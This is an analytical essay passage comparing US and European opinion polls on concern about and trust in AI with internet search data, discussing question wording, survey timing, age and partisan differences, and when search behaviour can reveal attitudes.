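Pollsters can choose a sample that represents the population and ask everyone the same question. Pew asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results by age. A separate Gallup survey, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), asks whether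 AI does more harm than good.

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew) | More concerned than excited, under 30 (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 39% |

Pew's 2021 question was longer and gave speech and picture recognition as examples, so the 2021 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. The large rise in concern came after that change, between 2022 and 2023. Since then the national figure has hardly moved, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. National search data don't include age, so they can't show shifts like these.

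Over the past year, Gallup's figure rose by eight points, while Pew's rose by two, which could be sampling error. Both results may be right, because someone can believe that AI does more harm than good without feeling more concerned about it than last year.

Question wording matters even more for extreme risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions rather than a change in opinion over the summer.

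Trust also depends on what people are asked to trust. In the Gallup survey, 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) instead asks how much of the time people can trust information that AI generates. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys in Europe and America found people wary of both AI and the executives promoting it. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* described a survey that month in which nearly half of young people expected AI to harm their careers. These attitudes all differ from the trust that Reddit users express when a chatbot answers correctly.

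A poll's publication date can also mislead. In October 2026, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear. AI had never been in the top ten before, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The results came out soon after September's surge of AI news, but Chapman had collected the data in the spring, so the surge can't have affected the answers.

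Ranks are also hard to compare across years, because a fear can move up the list when other fears fade or when the survey adds questions, so percentages are more useful. In 2025, Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* found that 49.2 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, but there is no 2024 figure to compare it with.

### When attention and concern moved apart

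Attention to AI and concern about it rose together after ChatGPT's release, but not in the two years that followed. The rank correlation in *The New Pro Se* suggests that searches for "AI" kept rising in nearly every quarter. Between the summers of 2023 and 2025, Pew's measure of concern fell from 52 to 50 percent, and the share of Gallup respondents who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40 to 31 percent. A forecaster who treated searches as a measure of fear would have expected both to rise.

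Pew's 2025 survey also ran from 9 to 15 June, just after searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped. Concern was one point lower than in the previous August, which is consistent with the suspicion that the jump had a technical cause. But a question about AI in daily life might miss a change in more specific fears. YouGov (2025) found that, compared with March of that year, more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry. Since fears can move in opposite directions, no single search term could measure all of them.

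People can also be concerned about AI without paying it much attention. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Many of them probably rarely search for AI.

It is harder to tell whether concern kept pace with attention in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans said in early October that AI was developing "too fast". The two polls asked different questions, so their results can't show a trend. Measuring September's effect on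 concern would require asking the same question in August and October.

Longer comparisons suggest that any change in concern differed between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. Many liberals may have become worried well before September 2026.

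### The best case for behavioural data

People may search for things they would not tell an interviewer. Moon and Barlev cite research finding that American regions with more searches for racist slurs gave Barack Obama fewer votes in 2008 than expected from earlier elections. The estimated loss was about 4 percent of the popular vote, an effect that polls had largely missed. In Russia, where people may be afraid to criticize the war in Ukraine, researchers used search data to find signs of dissent that official polls did not show.

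The argument that searches reveal attitudes people hide in surveys is weaker for fear of AI, because about half of Americans tell pollsters they are more concerned than excited about it. It may be stronger for uses of AI that people find embarrassing or that break a rule, such as cheating on coursework or relying on a chatbot for company. But there is no good evidence yet that searches reveal hidden attitudes to AI.

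The argument that search data picks up changes faster than surveys has more support. Pew asks its question about once a year, over about a week, and would miss a scare that started and faded between surveys. Daily search data showed the brief surge in Italian searches for VPNs during the ChatGPT ban, but few searches about AI have such a clear purpose.

Search data can also be checked against surveys. Moon and Barlev describe research that validated searches about sadness, stress and other negative emotions against British polls, then used them to follow changes in mood during the pandemic. For AI, the most direct test would be to ask members of a browsing panel how they feel about it and compare their answers with their searches. If worried people searched for "will AI take my job" no more often than anyone else, the phrase would be useless as a measure of fear, even if searches for it closely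 tracked the news.
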